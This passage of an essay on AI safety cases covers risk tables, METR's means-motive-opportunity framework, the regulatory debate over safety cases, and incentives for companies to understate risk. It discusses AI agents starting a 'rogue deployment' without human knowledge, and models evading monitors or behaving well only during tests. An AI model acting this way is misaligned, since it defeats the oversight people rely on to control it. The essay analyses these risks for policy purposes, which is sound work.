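| Chance that it could succeed if nothing stopped it | 0.2% | 20% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 100% | 10% |
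| **Yearly risk** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| Yearly risk without any safety work | 0.1% | 10% |
| Yearly risk if the chance of being able to succeed rose to 40% | 20% | 0.2% |

Company A is safe only because its model is weak. Company B's model would be as likely as Company A's to attempt a catastrophe if the company hadn't trained it not to, so the training and safeguards together remove 9.9 percentage points of risk. If both companies released a model with a 40 percent chance of being able to succeed, Company A's risk would rise 200-fold while Company B's would double. Someone who saw only the two headline figures would have no reason to prefer either company.

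A risk report could show the difference by including all six rows. Readers could use the first three to see why the risk is low, the risk without safety work to work out the counterfactual reduction, and the last row to see how long the company could rely on its present methods.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* already separates the evidence in this way, into means (what harmful actions an AI system could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether safeguards would let an attempt succeed). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR did not attach probabilities to these judgments, so nobody can multiply them or compare them with next year's.

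The last row of the table is optimistic because it changes only one factor. A more capable model may also be better at evading monitors and at behaving well only during tests. Limited ability therefore supports Anthropic's argument in two ways, because the models can't do much damage and probably can't hide much either. As models improve, they can do more damage, and the evidence for the other two factors weakens. A company would have to estimate all three factors again for the stronger model and test its monitors against models trained to evade them.

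### An ideal rule or a stamp of approval

The AI Futures Project has published opposing views on whether regulators should make AI development depend on arguments of this kind. In August 2026 the group described a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as its best guess at the ideal system of regulation. In November one of its members, Westover, warned that nobody yet has a principled way to judge safety cases, so requiring them would probably give companies a stamp of approval for continuing dangerous work.

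The argument for assessing risk is that it targets the danger itself, so a company benefits from withdrawing a misbehaving model as well as from slowing down. Assessors could also require plans for surprises, such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than anyone expected. If the argument for safety was strong, the company could proceed and use the better model for safety research.

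But Westover points out that without an agreed standard, auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. The August proposal similarly conceded that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that nobody could prove the assessor's judgment was biased.

Westover also argues that accurate judgments would not be enough. Even if a company could always tell whether releasing a model would cause direct harm, someone could steal a model it had withheld. A company that waits until a model fails the test before it stops may stop too late. The rule would also give companies a reason to keep models to themselves and to avoid tests in which the models might misbehave, so outsiders would know less about what AI can do.

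These last objections apply only to rules that check models before deployment. The August proposal would assess the risk from everything a company does, including its internal use of AI, and could count poor security against the company. The two plans also start similarly. The August proposal starts with a temporary pause or limits on how companies use computing power, because these need less preparation. Westover would start with similar limits, or with a ban on using recent models for AI research, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment.

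The remaining disagreement is over whether assessments will soon be good enough to rely on, and METR's October review supports Westover's position. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the company's methods rate risk as "low" for every safe model and for 80 percent of dangerous ones. A "low" rating then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 to 1 in favour of safety, and should reduce the assessor's estimate from 20 to about 17 percent. A rule that let the company proceed on that evidence would offer very little protection.

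### When a company estimates its own risk

A company that writes its own safety case has a financial interest in what it concludes. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed the frameworks of five AI companies from 2023 to 2025. None stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. The paper calls for companies to state the probability that they will fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to notice it, or fail to contain it, with an allowance for threats nobody has thought of.

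Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid the calculation because an honest total would alarm investors and politicians. That is a guess about motives, and a company might also withhold a number because it doesn't trust the estimate. But they have a good reply to the worry that critics would attack any published figure. They argue that the main reason to publish a figure is to expose it to criticism.

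The incentive can distort the result even when the analysts are honest. Suppose reasonable assumptions give estimates from 0.5 to 4.5 percent, with a central estimate of 1.5 percent, and the company's analysts sincerely prefer those that give 0.5 percent. The reported risk is then a third of the central estimate. That is a reduction of about 1.6 halvings, almost as large as the one the biosecurity panel credited to a whole package of safeguards.

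Companies sometimes publish findings that make them look worse. Besides raising its misalignment rating, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses the company's admission that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, though this is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

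Outside reviewers reduce the problem, but the company still controls much of what they can publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, about two weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check how METR reached those conclusions.

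Missing evidence can also make a company look safer than it is. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have overestimated how much the monitoring reduced risk.

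In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more of the underlying evidence. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could judge both the risk and the evaluators. Trade secrets limit what can be published, as the November redactions show.

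Companies rewarded for having a low total risk have reason to play down the danger of their models. Rewarding them for reducing risk would instead give them reason to exaggerate how dangerous the models would be without their safety work. For example, Company B could raise its claimed reduction from 9.9 to 19.9 percentage points by saying that an untrained version of its model would certainly attempt a catastrophe, instead of having a 50 percent chance of doing so. Its reported risk would still be 0.1 percent, so an assessor who checked only that figure would not notice the exaggeration.
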